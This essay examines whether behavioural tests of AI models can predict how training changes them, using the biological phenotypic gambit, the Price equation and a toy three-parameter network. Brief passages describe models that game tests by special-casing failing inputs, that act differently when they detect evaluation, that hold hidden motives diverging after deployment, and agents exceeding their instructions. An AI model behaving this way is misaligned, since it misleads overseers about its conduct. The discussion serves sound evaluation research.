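# Whether behavioural evaluation can stand in for parameters when training selects among behaviours

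## What it would mean for behaviour to stand in for parameters

Behavioural evaluation means giving an AI model questions or tasks and judging it by its outputs alone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this the dominant way to assess whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, conform to their makers' intentions. After an evaluation, a developer may release whichever version scored better, or use the test as a reward in the next round of training.

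Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and the model's outputs change only as a result. Many different sets of parameters give the same outputs, so someone who knows only how a model behaves may not be able to predict what training will turn it into. Whether behaviour is enough depends on the kind of training and the kind of prediction.

### Parameters, behaviour and the map between them

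A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses the common term "weight" for a connection's strength and describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Parameters and weights mean the same thing here, and a large language model has billions of them.

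*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses "behaviour" broadly, to mean patterns of action that arise as an agent interacts with its environment. For predicting training, it is easier to define behaviour more narrowly, as the outputs a model gives, or the probabilities it gives them, over a stated set of inputs. The inputs must be stated because two models can agree on a thousand exam questions and differ on the next. The choice between outputs and probabilities matters too, because a model that gives the right answer with probability 0.51 behaves the same as one that gives it with probability 0.99 if we record only the most likely answer, but not if we record probabilities.

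The parameter-to-behaviour map is the rule that connects the two levels. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, define it for networks that learn from labelled examples as a map M that takes each parameter setting θ to the function f that the network computes with those parameters. They wanted the map because a training algorithm searches among parameter settings, while the properties people care about belong to the functions. M turns a path through parameter space into a path through function space. It cannot be inverted, because several parameter settings can produce the same function.

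A model's parameters determine its behaviour, and that behaviour, together with the examiner's marking scheme, determines its test score. Each step can discard information. Santos-Grueiro defines a behavioural test as a finite procedure that interacts with a model and produces a result "based solely on observable behavior". This covers full transcripts as well as single percentages, but not readings of the network's internal activity.

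### How training changes a model, and what "selects" means

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then refine it. Four methods of refinement recur in experiments on this subject.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on chosen examples of the outputs they want. The International AI Safety Report gives the case of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

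In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of being given example answers. Training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, usually a more powerful one, by training directly on its outputs.

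A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, lets a developer carry out any of these with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains added pairs of thin matrices, whose product is added to the frozen weights. The "rank" is the width of the thin matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the 16.8 million frozen ones. In one set-up in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher had adapters of rank 32 and the student had adapters of rank 64.

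People often say that training "selects" for some behaviour, and the word covers two different processes.

One process is selection among candidates, in which each of several whole models gets a score and the high scorers survive or get copied. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe the textbook version, the genetic algorithm, which scores a population of networks, takes the best performers, and adds random noise to their weights to produce the next generation. The candidates can also be the deployed copies of a model family or the successive versions of an agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) calls either group a lineage and applies an evolutionary model to it.

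The other process is gradient training, which adjusts a single model instead of copying some models and eliminating others. The algorithm works out how the score would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the score fastest. If θ is the current parameter setting, S is the score and η is a small step size, the new setting is θ + η∇S(θ), where ∇S(θ) is the list of those responses. Computing the update requires the score and also information about how the outputs would change if the parameters changed, which the current parameter values determine.

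Reinforcement learning on a language model normally changes the parameters through a sequence of gradient steps. In ordinary speech it can sound like selection among models, because the model tries several outputs and the better-rewarded ones "win", but the winners are outputs. Real development mixes gradient steps with selection among models. According to the International AI Safety Report, developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until the results meet their specifications. Gradient steps change the parameters within a round, and if the developer drops a disappointing version between rounds, that is selection among models.

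### Three questions in one

"Can behaviour stand in for parameters?" is too coarse to have one answer. It splits into three.

(a) *Can behaviour predict which candidate is selected?* Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model and will keep one. Someone with behavioural measurements of all twenty tries to predict which one the developer will keep.

(b) *Can behaviour predict how behaviour changes under further training?* Suppose the developer has already chosen a model and is about to train it to write secure code. The developer wants to predict whether the model will get better at this, how quickly, and what else will change. Side effects, meaning changes that the training didn't target, are the hardest to predict from behaviour.

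(c) *Can behaviour predict how the resulting model acts on inputs nobody tested?* After training, the model is used in situations that no test covered.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Question (a) looks the easiest, at least for a single round. If the contest scores only outputs, two candidates that give the same outputs on its inputs get the same score, whatever their parameters. That argument does not help with (c), as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* shows using a theory that is itself behavioural in spirit. The theory predicts an AI system's motives from which patterns of cognition, through the actions they produce in training, do most to cause their own selection. Several quite different motives produce the same best-scoring behaviour in training, and they can lead to radically different conduct once the system is deployed.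 The post argues only that this could happen and reports no experiment, but its logic is enough to show that a good answer to (a) does not answer (c).

### A network with three parameters

A small example shows how the three questions differ. A network has three parameters, a, b and c, and only two possible inputs, "task 1" and "task 2". Its answer to task 1 is the product ab, and its answer to task 2 is ac. Both answers therefore depend on a, while b affects only task 1 and c only task 2. The parameter-to-behaviour map takes (a, b, c) to (ab, ac).

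Here are three settings of it.

| Setting (a, b, c) | Answer to task 1 (ab) | Answer to task 2 (ac) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

All three output 1 on both inputs. The network has no other inputs, so an examiner who sees only outputs cannot tell the three apart. Any setting of the form (t, 1/t, 1/t), where t is a non-zero number, gives the same two outputs, so a whole curve of parameter settings produces this behaviour. Moving along the curve is an example of a symmetry, a change of parameters that leaves the behaviour the same on every input.

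The settings (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5) behave differently, but an examiner who tests only task 1 sees no difference. The second setting answers 1 and 5, so testing task 2 as well would reveal it.

The examiner can be ignorant of the parameters for two reasons. One is too little testing, which is why the examiner can't tell (1, 1, 1) from (1, 1, 5), and this is the problem behind question (c). The other is that some parameters differ without any difference in behaviour, so the examiner can't tell (1, 1, 1) from (2, 0.5, 0.5) even after testing everything there is to test. Question (b) is whether this second kind of ignorance does any harm, that is, whether the three networks in the table will still agree with one another after somebody trains each of them in the same way on task 1 alone.

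### Why one would want behaviour to be enough

The most obvious reason to evaluate behaviour instead of parameters is that parameters are hard to interpret. The International AI Safety Report says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". Having a model's billions of parameters is not enough to know what it will do, and the usual way to find out is to run it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, add that even legible parameters could not fully explain the behaviour of an agent, a model with memory and tools that acts over many steps. An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings and on what has happened to it so far. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining which action occurs. This is a good argument for observing agents at work. It is less relevant to predicting training, because the surroundings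 do not determine how a gradient step changes the model.

Many outside evaluators have to rely on a model's behaviour because they can't examine its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some of the network's intermediate activity. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

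The exceptions are getting larger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters account of an arrangement between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to the models' architecture, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than they do.

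Behaviour also gives a common measure for networks with different numbers of layers. Their parameters do not match up one to one, so one network cannot be directly subtracted from the other, but both can be given the same test. Zhang and colleagues cite CogBench, a set of seven psychological experiments with ten measures of performance, which researchers have run on 35 language models of different sizes and training histories. The comparison indicated that parameter count and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning both had a significant effect on the results.

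Training also gives us a reason to hope that a forecaster can rely on behaviour alone. When the reward depends only on outputs, models that produce the same outputs get the same reward, even if their parameters differ. Cherep and colleagues propose linking behavioural evaluation more closely to training. They would use behavioural tests to find a property that the task score misses, convert it into a training signal or a criterion for choosing models, and then test the changed model again. Anyone who uses behaviour to guide training in this way would like to know in advance how the model will change.

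### Why one might doubt it

Some of the doubt about behavioural evaluation concerns scores that record too little of the behaviour. Cherep and colleagues imagine two coding agents that must repair a bug, where success means passing the supplied tests. One writes special cases for exactly the inputs that fail, the other finds and fixes the general fault, and both pass. By Cherep and colleagues' definition, a metric M fails to identify a property φ if two agents have equal M but different φ. Passing the tests therefore fails to identify sound repair.

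The same thing happens in real systems. Cherep and colleagues describe how Raffin and co-workers compared walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning with simple oscillators that ignored the sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers performed much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

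A score that covers too little behaviour can be improved by testing more, provided the added behaviour is of the right kind. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) considers models that estimate physical quantities from images. Scoring only the final number does not distinguish a model that locates the object and reads the scale from one that just produces a plausible number. Changing the scale label helps, but it cannot distinguish a model that tracks the object and ignores the scale from one that always gives the same number, because neither changes its answer. Telling those two apart requires a different kind of probe rather than a more sensitive version of the same one.

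Even with better probes, a test is finite. Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about a model behaviourally equivalent under a test if they predict exactly the same distribution of observable results, and points out that such hypotheses may disagree about everything outside the test. The problem is worse if the model can pick up signs that it is being tested and act accordingly, which has become more common according to the International AI Safety Report. In Santos-Grueiro's view, a test can still expose failures and bound behaviour within its range, but it cannot by itself certify behaviour beyond that range. How much this matters in practice depends on how often models that agree on a broad test diverge elsewhere, and a proof that they can diverge does not establish how often they do.

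Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate and no one can correct them. Evaluators have an obvious interest in more access, but Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that testers find weaknesses more effectively when they can see a model's internal activity than when they can only query it.

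The doubt peculiar to training would remain even if the behavioural test were perfect. In the three-parameter network, an examiner can test both tasks and learn all of the network's behaviour without learning whether a is 1, 2 or 0.5, but a gradient step uses the actual value of a. For networks in general, a matrix called the kernel describes how a step on one input affects the output on another, and it has to be computed from the parameters. Naomi Saphra of Harvard University's Kempner Institute makes a related complaint about her own field in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says researchers concentrate too much on the finished model, when the reasons it works as it does lie in its training history.

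None of this shows that the hidden differences are large enough, in the models people train, to make a forecast from behaviour inaccurate. Biologists have faced the same uncertainty for decades. They can usually see an animal's traits but not the genes behind them, so they often predict evolution from the fitness of the traits alone, an approach known as the phenotypic gambit.

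## The same bet in biology and how it has fared

Genes are related to an animal's behaviour roughly as parameters are to a network's. Selection acts on what the animal does, because that affects how many offspring it leaves, but the offspring inherit its genes. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, writes the path from genes to reproductive success as two functions. The function ν maps a genotype γ (all of an individual's gene variants) to a phenotype φ (all of its traits), and ω maps the phenotype to the number of the individual's eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. Reproductive success is therefore ω(ν(γ)), just as a model's test score depends on its behaviour, which depends on its parameters.

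A biologist who makes the phenotypic gambit leaves out ν and works with ω alone.

### What the gambit assumes

The gambit, which Alan Grafen set out in 1984, is to treat inheritance as if it were as simple as possible. Osinga and Marshall, in *Strategy and sub-strategy dynamics in an evolutionary game*, describe it as modelling selection on traits as if a single haploid locus controlled them. A locus is a place in the genome, and a haploid individual carries one copy of it, whereas birds and humans carry two. Each strategy has its own gene variant, or allele, at that locus, so an individual plays one strategy and passes it on intact.

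The gambit also treats payoffs as numbers of offspring, so that a strategy with a payoff 10 per cent above average increases its share of the population by 10 per cent in a generation. And it assumes enough mutation that a better strategy never fails to spread merely because no animal has it.

These assumptions are false of most animals that biologists study, but biologists bet that the predictions will be right anyway. The usual prediction is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a concept John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy is an ESS if, once nearly everyone plays it, any alternative that a few individuals play becomes rarer. Formally, S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), where E(S, T) is the payoff to S against T.

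Grafen later conceded that the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies lets biologists work out the consequences of assuming optimality but does not justify the assumption. He also wrote that field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that selection leads animals to act as if maximising fitness, while most mathematical geneticists hold that selection doesn't maximise fitness in any useful sense. He thinks a careful definition of fitness resolves much of this disagreement in the field biologists' favour.

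### A bargaining game, with and without genes

Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that the neglected map from genotype to phenotype can change the course of evolution qualitatively, in ways that no one could predict from phenotypes. The Nash demand game is an example. Two players each demand a share of a resource. If the demands total no more than the whole, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. With three possible demands, the payoffs to the player on the left are as follows:

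| Own demand | Opponent demands 1/3 | Opponent demands 1/2 | Opponent demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that offspring inherit their parent's demand directly. Demanding 1/2 is an ESS, because in a population where everyone does it, a rare individual who demands 1/3 gets only 1/3 and one who demands 2/3 gets nothing. The only other stable outcome is a population in which half demand 1/3 and half demand 2/3. Both kinds earn 1/3 on average, and a newcomer who demands 1/2 earns only 1/4. So a biologist who makes the gambit expects either universal fair division or an even mixture of modest and greedy individuals.

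Now give the animals two copies of the relevant gene and let them mate at random. There are two alleles, A and a. Individuals with two copies of A demand 1/3, those with two copies of a demand 2/3, and those with one of each demand 1/2. If q is the frequency of a, the three kinds make up (1 − q)², q² and 2q(1 − q) of the newborns. Their payoffs are:

- 1/3 for those who demand 1/3
- (1 − q²)/2 for those who demand 1/2
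- (2/3) × (1 − q)² for those who demand 2/3, who get paid only when they meet one of the (1 − q)² who demand 1/3

Both alleles can be present at equilibrium only if a copy of A and a copy of a do equally well on average across the bodies that carry them. This condition gives 10q² − q − 1 = 0, where q is the frequency of a, so q is about 0.37. Allele a does better than A below this frequency and worse above it, so the equilibrium is stable.

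At that point 39.7 per cent of the population demand 1/3, 46.6 per cent demand 1/2 and 13.7 per cent demand 2/3. Neither of the gambit's predictions is close to this. The payoffs are also unequal. Those who demand 1/2 get 0.431, against 0.333 for those who demand 1/3 and 0.264 for those who demand 2/3. They still can't take over, because they are Aa, and when two of them mate, on average a quarter of their young are AA and a quarter are aa, so half of the offspring don't behave like their parents.

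The result depends on the assumed map from genotype to behaviour. If AA individuals had been the ones to demand 1/2, fair division could have bred true and the gambit might have worked. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the payoff table alone.

### The streetcar

The best defence of the gambit accepts that such cases occur but argues that they don't last. Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, starts from Sewall Wright's picture of a population climbing an "adaptive topography", a landscape whose height is average fitness. Hammerstein shows that the picture works for a problem with one locus but fails in a similar model with two, even when an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. In a game, fitness does depend on what others do, which can only make the problem worse.

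He replies that a population is like a streetcar. Its current alleles may halt it at a stop far from the optimum, but a new mutation can set it moving again. It stays permanently only at a stop where no mutant phenotype would do better. Whether one would do better depends on payoffs, which the phenotypic analysis gets right. The gambit may therefore hold in the long run even if it fails in the short run.

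Suppose, for example, that a mutation in the demand game's stuck population creates an allele B that makes every carrier demand 1/2, whatever the other copy is. Carriers earn 0.431 when the population average is 0.370, so B at first grows by about 17 per cent a generation. Its carriers keep earning more than anyone else as it spreads, until everyone demands 1/2. After that, any allele that makes its carriers demand a different amount dies out.

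This justifies the gambit only if B is a mutation that the animal's biology can produce, B escapes accidental loss while only a few individuals carry it, and the payoffs stay constant throughout. But Rubin argues that even in the long term, the match between phenotypic predictions and actual outcomes isn't robust across all plausible assumptions about the genetics. The disagreement is about how freely mutation supplies new phenotypes, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

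Even if a population always reaches a stable outcome, a game may have several, and the genetic details can decide which one the population reaches. Osinga and Marshall show this with two models of a game in which relatives can help one another and each player occupies one of two roles. In one model, selection acts on whole strategies, such as "help in both roles". In the other, it acts separately on a gene for each role. For the parameter values they use as an illustration, both models have the same two stable outcomes, in which everybody helps in both roles or nobody helps in either.

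The boundary between the two outcomes differs between the models, however. In a population made up only of individuals who help in both roles and individuals who never help, helping spreads in the whole-strategy model if the helpers start above 41.1 per cent. In the separate-gene model the threshold is 43.9 per cent. A population that starts with 42 per cent helpers therefore ends with universal helping in the first model and none in the second. The gap between the thresholds is small here, so most starting points lead to the same outcome in both models, but a list of stable behaviours is not enough to predict the outcome for a population near the boundary.

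### When ignoring genes misleads

Games suit behaviour that comes in a few distinct kinds. For traits that vary by degree, such as size or boldness, biologists use the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection gradient β lists how much relative fitness rises when each trait increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how much of each trait's variation comes from additive gene effects, the kind that parents reliably pass on. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much the genes that raise one trait also raise or lower another.

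Someone who can observe only traits has P, the covariance matrix of the traits, and the gambit is to use P in place of G. If G is a multiple of P, so that G = kP, then Gβ and Pβ point the same way for every β, and the prediction is wrong only about the speed of change. If G isn't a multiple of P, the predicted direction is wrong for some selection gradients. The gambit can still succeed by luck, if Gβ and Pβ happen to point the same way for the actual β. In the extreme case, a trait varies widely and strongly affects survival, but none of the variation is heritable, so direct selection on it changes nothing in the next generation.

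P and G come apart because surroundings also shape traits. A well-fed nestling may be both large and bold for reasons it will never pass on. Brommer and Kluen (2012), in *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, describe the observed correlation between two traits X and Y as a weighted sum of a genetic and an environmental correlation:

r_P = r_G √(h²_X h²_Y) + r_E √((1 − h²_X)(1 − h²_Y))

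The heritability h² is the share of a trait's variance that is due to additive gene effects. For behaviour it is usually around 0.3 or lower, so the observed correlation between two behaviours weights the environmental correlation more heavily than the genetic one. Suppose both heritabilities are 0.2, the genetic correlation is −0.5 and the environmental correlation is +0.4. The observed correlation is then −0.10 + 0.32 = +0.22, which is positive although the genetic correlation is negative. An observer would expect selection to raise one trait to raise the other too, but it would lower the other.

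### How the bet has done with real animals

Testing the gambit means estimating G, which requires many animals whose family relationships are known. Brommer and Kluen spent three breeding seasons studying wild blue tits in south-western Finland. When nestlings were about two days old, they swapped some between pairs of nests to separate the effect of a bird's genes from that of the nest it grew up in. Two weeks later they tested 2,896 nestlings from 271 families. They counted how often each bird struggled while held still (fewer struggles meant more docility), timed its breathing, and scored its aggression from 1 to 5 while measuring its legs, head, wings and tail. Heritabilities ranged from 16 to 29 per cent.

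| Pair of traits | Trait correlation | Genetic correlation | P-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression and docility | −0.463 | −0.747 | 0.043 |
| Aggression and breathing rate | −0.278 | −0.503 | 0.15 |
| Breathing rate and docility | 0.372 | 0.429 | 0.81 |

The trait and genetic correlations have the same sign in all three pairs. A joint test found no significant difference between them (P = 0.16), and Brommer and Kluen conclude that the trait correlations describe the genetic ones reasonably well overall, while underestimating one of them. That seems fair, but the test could have missed sizeable differences because the genetic correlations have standard errors between 0.12 and 0.21. The genetic estimate is also larger than the trait estimate in every pair.

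The breeder's equation gives an idea of how much the error in the top row could matter. Suppose both traits are measured in standard deviations and selection favours aggression and docility equally, with a gradient of 1 on each, which is far too strong to be realistic but keeps the numbers simple. Someone who knew the heritabilities and used the trait correlation in place of the genetic one would predict a rise of 0.19 in aggression and 0.06 in docility. With the genetic correlation, aggression rises by 0.13 and docility doesn't change. The exact zero means little given the standard errors, but a correlation with the right sign and the wrong size was enough to predict an improvement in docility where the genetic correlation gives none.

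Results in zebrafish were more mixed. Crespel, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, bred 36 families from 24 adults and measured about 800 of the offspring. They compared two metabolic rates, at rest and at maximum effort, with eight other traits, including growth, swimming speed, risk-taking and sociability. Across the 16 pairs, the trait correlations and the genetic correlations were correlated at r = 0.73, and their signs mostly matched, but their sizes did not. The slope relating genetic to trait correlations was 1.6, whereas it would be 1 if the gambit held, and the scatter was wide. Crespel and colleagues call the gambit "only partially supported".

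They also infer that selection on metabolism would probably not change swimming or behaviour, because none of the genetic correlations with those traits reached significance. That is hard to conclude from these data. For maximum metabolic rate and swimming speed, the trait correlation (0.53) and the genetic estimate (0.47) were close, but the confidence interval for the genetic estimate ran from −0.12 to 1.06. With intervals that wide, a nonsignificant result could mean either that there is no genetic correlation or that the study failed to detect one.

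The clearest failure again came from blue tits. In *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007) ran a similar large swapping experiment and measured four colour traits and two skeletal traits. Growing up in the same nest produced positive correlations between all the traits, which hid negative genetic correlations between some of the colour traits and the skeletal ones. The same sign reversal as in the invented numbers above therefore occurred in a wild population. The colour traits had little heritable variation, and the formula leads us to expect such errors under that condition. Hadfield and colleagues concluded that the gambit cannot be made for these traits, and suspected that the problem may be common wherever parents have large effects or traits trade off against each other.

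A recent experiment on guppies reports both kinds of correlation, though it wasn't designed to test the gambit. Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic (2026), in *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, timed how long 399 captive fish took to leave a dark shelter and recorded which were still alive at 15 to 16 months. About two thirds survived, and shyer fish, which took longer to emerge, were more likely to do so. The correlation between emergence time and survival was 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.38), and the correlation between their genetic components was 0.40 (0.05 to 0.69). The link looks stronger in the genes than in the behaviour, but the intervals overlap so much that the two correlations could be equal.

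On this evidence, trait correlations predict the sign of genetic correlations fairly well but their size poorly. An earlier review of behaviour, which Brommer and Kluen cite and which had data on 13 species, found much the same. Hadfield's birds show that even the signs can differ when heritability is low and families share an environment.

### What does not carry over to training

Ordinary gradient training doesn't involve sexual reproduction, so no second parent contributes half of the parameters and breaks up a successful combination, the way mating breaks up the pairing of A with a in the demand game. The genetic algorithm that Midler and Vazquez describe doesn't recombine parents either, since it copies whole networks and adds noise. Neither method therefore has Rubin's sort of failure, where the best-rewarded behaviour doesn't breed true.

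The shared nest has no direct counterpart either. A network's parameters determine its output probabilities on any given input, so no uninherited part of behaviour can mask the inherited part. If behaviour misleads someone about the course of gradient training, there must be another cause.

One candidate is familiar from biology, where a gene that affects several traits ties their evolution together. In the three-parameter network, the parameter a does something similar because it enters the answers to both tasks. For a gradient step, the counterpart of G is the kernel, which depends on the model's current parameters rather than on variation across a population.

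The streetcar argument carries over only in part, because it relies on mutations to get a population moving again. When all three parameters of the small network are zero, it answers 0 to both tasks, and so does the network with parameters (1, 0, 0). Suppose both are trained by gradient steps to increase their answer to task 1, which is ab. In the second network, b starts to rise at once because a is already 1. In the first, changing only a or only b leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and exact gradient steps never change the parameters. Random noise in the parameters would get training moving, as a mutation might for a population.

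## Choosing among finished models by their scores

Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, tests them all, keeps the five with the best scores unchanged and deletes the rest. No case is more favourable to using behavioural evaluation in place of parameters. An exact copy of a network behaves exactly like the original, so a forecaster can treat everything the tests measured as fully inherited.

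### The Price equation

The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates the effect of choosing among types from the effect of changing them. Frank (2025) uses it in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* to argue that natural selection, gradient descent and many other procedures have the same mathematical structure.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let type i make up a share qᵢ of a population of models and have a trait value zᵢ, which can be any number that describes the model, such as its accuracy or how often it refuses a request. After selection, type i makes up a share wᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is its relative fitness. The new shares must add up to 1, so the average of w is 1. The copies may also differ from their originals, in which case their trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The change in the average trait is the new average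 minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Collecting the parts that contain Δzᵢ gives

Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket is E(wz) − E(z). Because E(w) = 1, this equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z. The remaining sum is the average of wΔz. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the change that comes from some types becoming more common. The alteration term, E(wΔz), is the change that comes from copies differing from their originals.

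If half of a population has fitness 1.2 and trait 1, and the other half has fitness 0.8 and trait 0, selection changes their shares to 60 and 40 per cent and raises the average trait from 0.5 to 0.6. The covariance gives the same increase, since E(wz) is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6, and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the copies are exact, that is the whole change. But if the developer then fine-tunes the copies, and this reduces the trait from 1 to 0.8 in the models that have it and leaves the others unchanged, the alteration term is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The average trait ends at 0.48, lower than it started, even though selection favoured the trait.

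Calculating the selection term takes two numbers for each type, its fitness and its trait value. The developer who keeps five of twenty versions gives those five a fitness of 4 and the others a fitness of 0, so the average value of any trait changes by the average of the five minus the average of the twenty. This includes traits the developer didn't select for. If the versions that persist longest with a hard task also tend to exceed their instructions, selecting for persistence will increase overstepping, and measurements of the twenty versions are enough to predict by how much.

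The equation has a selection term even for a trait that nobody measured, but nobody can calculate that term. The equation also doesn't predict the fitnesses. Frank describes its various forms as "simply notational descriptions for change", and w in them is whatever the actual change in shares is. If the test score alone determines how many copies each model gets, w is the score divided by the average score. If running costs or a launch date also affect the number of copies, a forecaster has to know about those.

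### Predicting a score from outputs

Scoring is sometimes the slow part, for instance when every candidate has to steer a simulated robot. Researchers who evolve networks therefore use surrogate models, which estimate a new candidate's score from the known scores of similar candidates. Two studies from 2019 compared defining similarity by the networks' weights with defining it by their outputs.

In *Prediction of neural network performance by phenotypic modeling*, Hagg, Stork and colleagues (2019) evolved small networks, with two or five hidden units, to drive a robot through a maze of rings. Each of the 40 evolutionary runs left about 900 controllers that reached different places by short routes. They trained surrogate models on the path lengths of 400 controllers, then used them to rank the rest. One surrogate compared the controllers' weights. Others compared the motor commands that the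 controllers produced from the same fixed list of made-up sensor readings, without running the maze. With 16 or more sets of readings, which give 32 or more output numbers, the output-based surrogates did at least as well as the weight-based one. Longer lists added little. Seven to nine underlying dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the longest output lists, so the controllers' behaviour was much simpler than the length of those lists suggested.

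In *Improving NeuroEvolution Efficiency by Surrogate Model-based Optimization with Phenotypic Distance Kernels* (Stork, Zaefferer and Bartz-Beielstein, 2019), the surrogate also guided the search by picking which mutant to score next. On a standard iris classification task, surrogates that compared the networks' genetic encodings did only slightly better than ordinary evolution, while those that compared the networks' outputs did significantly better.

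The three-parameter network suggests why weights can be a poor guide. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences between parameters, (2, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 3) are both 2 away from (1, 1, 1), so a surrogate that uses this distance treats them as equally similar to it. But the networks at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) both output 1 and 1, while the network at (1, 1, 3) outputs 1 and 3.

Output-based surrogates depend heavily on the inputs used to compare networks. Stork and colleagues tested several input sets on a task of identifying types of glass. With the 214 real samples as inputs, the search did as well as ordinary evolution that scored 100 times as many networks. With artificial inputs spread across the possible range of measurements, it only matched ordinary evolution that scored ten times as many, and larger artificial sets were no better than smaller ones. The real samples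 had an advantage because the score was accuracy on those same samples, so networks with identical outputs on them must have identical scores. Networks that agree on artificial inputs may still classify the real samples differently.

The hundredfold figure also overstates the saving because producing a network's outputs on every real sample takes about as much work as scoring it. The saving would be real only in problems where scoring takes much more computation than running the network. Both studies used networks that are tiny by today's standards. Still, they are good evidence that outputs on the right inputs can replace weights for predicting a network's present score. Neither study tested whether outputs can predict how a network's mutated copies would score, and they can fail to do so even for a network with three parameters.

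### Equal scores, unequal copies

Suppose the right answer to both tasks is 1, and the examiner measures a network's error as the sum of its squared mistakes on the two tasks. The settings (1, 1, 1), (2, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2, 2) all have zero error. Their fitnesses are equal, so the selection term is zero for every trait, and if copying is exact, only chance can change their shares.

Now let copying add independent random noise to each parameter, with mean 0 and variance σ². Write the noise in a and b as εₐ and ε_b. The answer to task 1 becomes

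(a + εₐ)(b + ε_b) = ab + aε_b + bεₐ + εₐε_b

Since ab = 1, everything after ab is the mistake. Its expected square is (a² + b²)σ² + σ⁴, because the cross terms average to zero. Task 2 works the same way with c in place of b, so the expected total error is

(2a² + b² + c²)σ² + 2σ⁴

| Setting | Error before copying | Expected error after copying, to leading order | With σ = 0.1, in full |
|---|---|---|---|
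| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 4σ² | 0.040 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 8.5σ² | 0.085 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 0 | 8.5σ² | 0.085 |

A large parameter magnifies the noise in whatever it multiplies. At (2, 0.5, 0.5), the 2 doubles any noise in b and c. At (0.5, 2, 2), the 2s double any noise in a on both tasks.

In the first round of copying, all the damage appears in the alteration term. In the next round, the examiner scores the noisy copies, and the selection term starts to favour the descendants of (1, 1, 1). Suppose that fitness is proportional to 1 minus the error and that σ is 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that each round adds fresh noise to a lineage's original setting, so the noise doesn't build up. If each of the three lineages starts with a third of the population, the expected share of (1, 1, 1) is more than half after 15 rounds. Someone who had tested the three original networks on every possible input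 would have predicted no change in the shares.

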